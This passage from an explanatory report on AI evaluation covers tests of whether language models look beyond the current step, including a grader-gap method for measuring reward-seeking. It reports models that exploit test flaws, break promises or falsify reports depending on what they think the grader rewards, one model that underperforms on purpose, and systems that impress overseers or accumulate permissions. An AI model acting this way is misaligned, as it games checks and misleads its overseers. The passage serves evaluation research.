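They later realised that the result didn't show foresight, because the offensive words were already in the prompt, next to their label. A model could learn to avoid the label without anticipating anything. In terms of the button test, changing the later consequence had also changed the present situation. Most of these InstructGPT models had also been trained on human-written examples and highly rated answers, not with reinforcement learning, so the experiment provided little evidence about the effect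 of reinforcement learning.

The researchers planned a better version with two sets of prompts. In the first, a natural reply would be the label alone. In the second, the model would also have to repeat the whole statement. Both sets would contain the offensive text. If the model avoided the label more strongly in the second set, the text that would come after the label would be a more likely cause of the avoidance.

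One critic doubted that even this would identify a non-myopic model. A model that predicts a polite assistant's words will avoid any label that usually leads to rude text, because a polite assistant would avoid it too. Avoiding the label lowers the loss on the next token, so it fits a one-step objective. The critic thought one should call the behaviour myopic in all of these cases or in none.

The researchers also suggested a test in which the two objectives conflict. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text. An ordinary word follows it 9,999 times, and the other time it is followed by a strange symbol and then a very long row of the letter "a". An accurate predictor gives the symbol a probability of 0.01%. A model that sacrificed accuracy now to make later predictions easier would give the symbol a higher probability, since the row of letters is trivial to predict.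 Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this, so a positive result would be surprising.

Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma could also test whether a language model is consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores the effects of its own output. The model would choose between two meaningless symbols in a series of separate conversations, and each choice would secretly affect the next reward. The symbols need to be meaningless because a model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may repeat what people have written about cooperation. Even with such symbols, the model could cooperate because of a misleading correlation, as the Q-learning agents did.

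### Stated preferences about time

A much easier test is to ask a language model whether it prefers a sum of money now or a larger sum later. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and found that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve.

This curve describes a pattern in the model's answers, but it is weak evidence about how far ahead the model looks when it acts. The model doesn't receive the money, and it was trained on a lot of text by people who discount hyperbolically. A system that predicts human answers one token at a time, without optimizing for any later token, could therefore produce the same curve.

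A test with real consequences for the model's task would be more informative. For example, an assistant with a limited number of tool calls could use one to tidy its notes, which would help it with a second task. The evaluator would vary only whether the assistant expects a second task. If the assistant tidies less often when it expects none, its choice depends on the later benefit. If the second task is in a separate episode with its own score, the test also shows whether the assistant will give up a tool call in one episode to do better in a later one.

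### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The tests so far rely on telling the model about a consequence, but a capable model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tried to change the model's beliefs directly. They studied whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as an automatic check in training.

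They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though certain facts were true. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used the feature. The grader gap is

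$$\text{rate}(\text{grader likes it, leadership doesn't}) - \text{rate}(\text{leadership likes it, grader doesn't}).$$

The grader and the leadership need opposing preferences so that the model can satisfy only one of them. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might infer that users like list comprehensions too, or might use them because it had read so much about them. If the model uses list comprehensions 90% of the time when the grader favors them and 10% when the leadership does, the gap is 80 percentage points.

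Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over three features of coding style, tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less.

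The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without it. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

They checked the measure on models whose inclinations they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests, and its average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, had learned a weaker tendency to exploit such flaws, and its gap changed far less. They also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership.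 On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three.

These checks are good evidence that the method detects which authority a model follows. The unmodified model's gap of 33 points suggests that the measure is better for comparing models than for proving that a model with a positive gap has a settled motive. The extra training may also change more than the intended belief. In a related trial, researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that it had already lost them, so it did badly on purpose.

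A large grader gap gives little information about how far ahead a model looks, because it would appear both in a model that optimizes only for a high score on its present answer and in one that pleases the grader now to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues include both in their definition of reward-seeking and don't try to separate them.

The method could be adapted to separate them. Both copies would learn that the grader rewards the same behaviour, but only one would learn that a high score affects which model the developer uses next year. Because the immediate reward would be equal, a model that cared only about the present score should behave the same in both cases. This test would replace the real consequences in the button test with beliefs about consequences. It would work only if the invented documents didn't change any other belief that affected the choice.

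### Long tasks and long-term preferences

People sometimes take the length of the tasks a system can complete as a sign of how far ahead it looks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this with a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

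The time horizon measures ability, and it can grow without any change in preferences. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a person. It completes half of all tasks that take a person about 11.6 hours. If its mistake rate halves, its time horizon doubles to about 23 hours, although it may care about the same rewards as before.

The length of the tasks an agent can complete doesn't show how much weight it gives to later rewards. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 can fail most ten-minute tasks because it is careless. An agent that gives no weight to later steps can complete a task lasting several days if an overseer's approval guides it at each step. A system can also plan carefully throughout a 16-hour task and be indifferent to everything after the final score.

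A system that can't carry out long plans is unlikely to do much harm with long-term goals, so testing a system's preferences becomes more important as its time horizon grows. But we can't tell from the time horizon alone whether a system would give up reward in this task for an advantage in the next one.

### What to measure in a short-sighted system

If careful tests find no sign that a system looks beyond the current step, evaluators can focus on what it does within that step. They should measure how often individual outputs are wrong and how much damage those errors do, including damage that occurs after the system's horizon.

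Average quality is a poor guide to rare harm. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. A test with 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous answer, but a service that gives ten million answers a day produces about 100 dangerous ones. A random sample would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one, so evaluators also have to search deliberately for questions that lead to dangerous answers.

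A one-step agent also has a reason to make its output look better than it is. Evaluators can measure this by scoring the same outputs twice, first as quickly as the overseers did in training and then with more time, expert help and knowledge of the results. If the quick scores rise from one version of the system to the next while the careful scores stay the same, the system is getting better at impressing its overseers but not at the task.

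These tests cover single outputs, but developers usually put a model inside a larger system with memory, tools and repeated calls. Suppose one call to a model estimates the long-run return of each option at γ = 0.9 and writes the estimates to a file. A second call then picks the option with the highest estimate. The second call is a one-step agent, so testing it alone would reveal no foresight. But the two calls together act like a far-sighted planner, pressing the button when the loss is 0.5 but not when it is 10.

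Evaluators should therefore also run the changed-consequence test on the whole arrangement. They can run it once with the memory in place and once with the memory wiped before every call. If the arrangement responds to later consequences only when the memory is in place, its foresight depends on what the memory keeps between calls. Evaluators can make the same comparison with and without a tool, or with and without an outer program that keeps the most successful copies.

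Some effects build up too slowly to show in any single choice. Evaluators therefore need to run the whole system, including the model's memory and tools, for many episodes and record what it accumulates, such as money, permissions, stored instructions and running programs. They also need to repeat the tests whenever developers lengthen the memory or add a tool, because the system can start to look further ahead even if the model stays the same.
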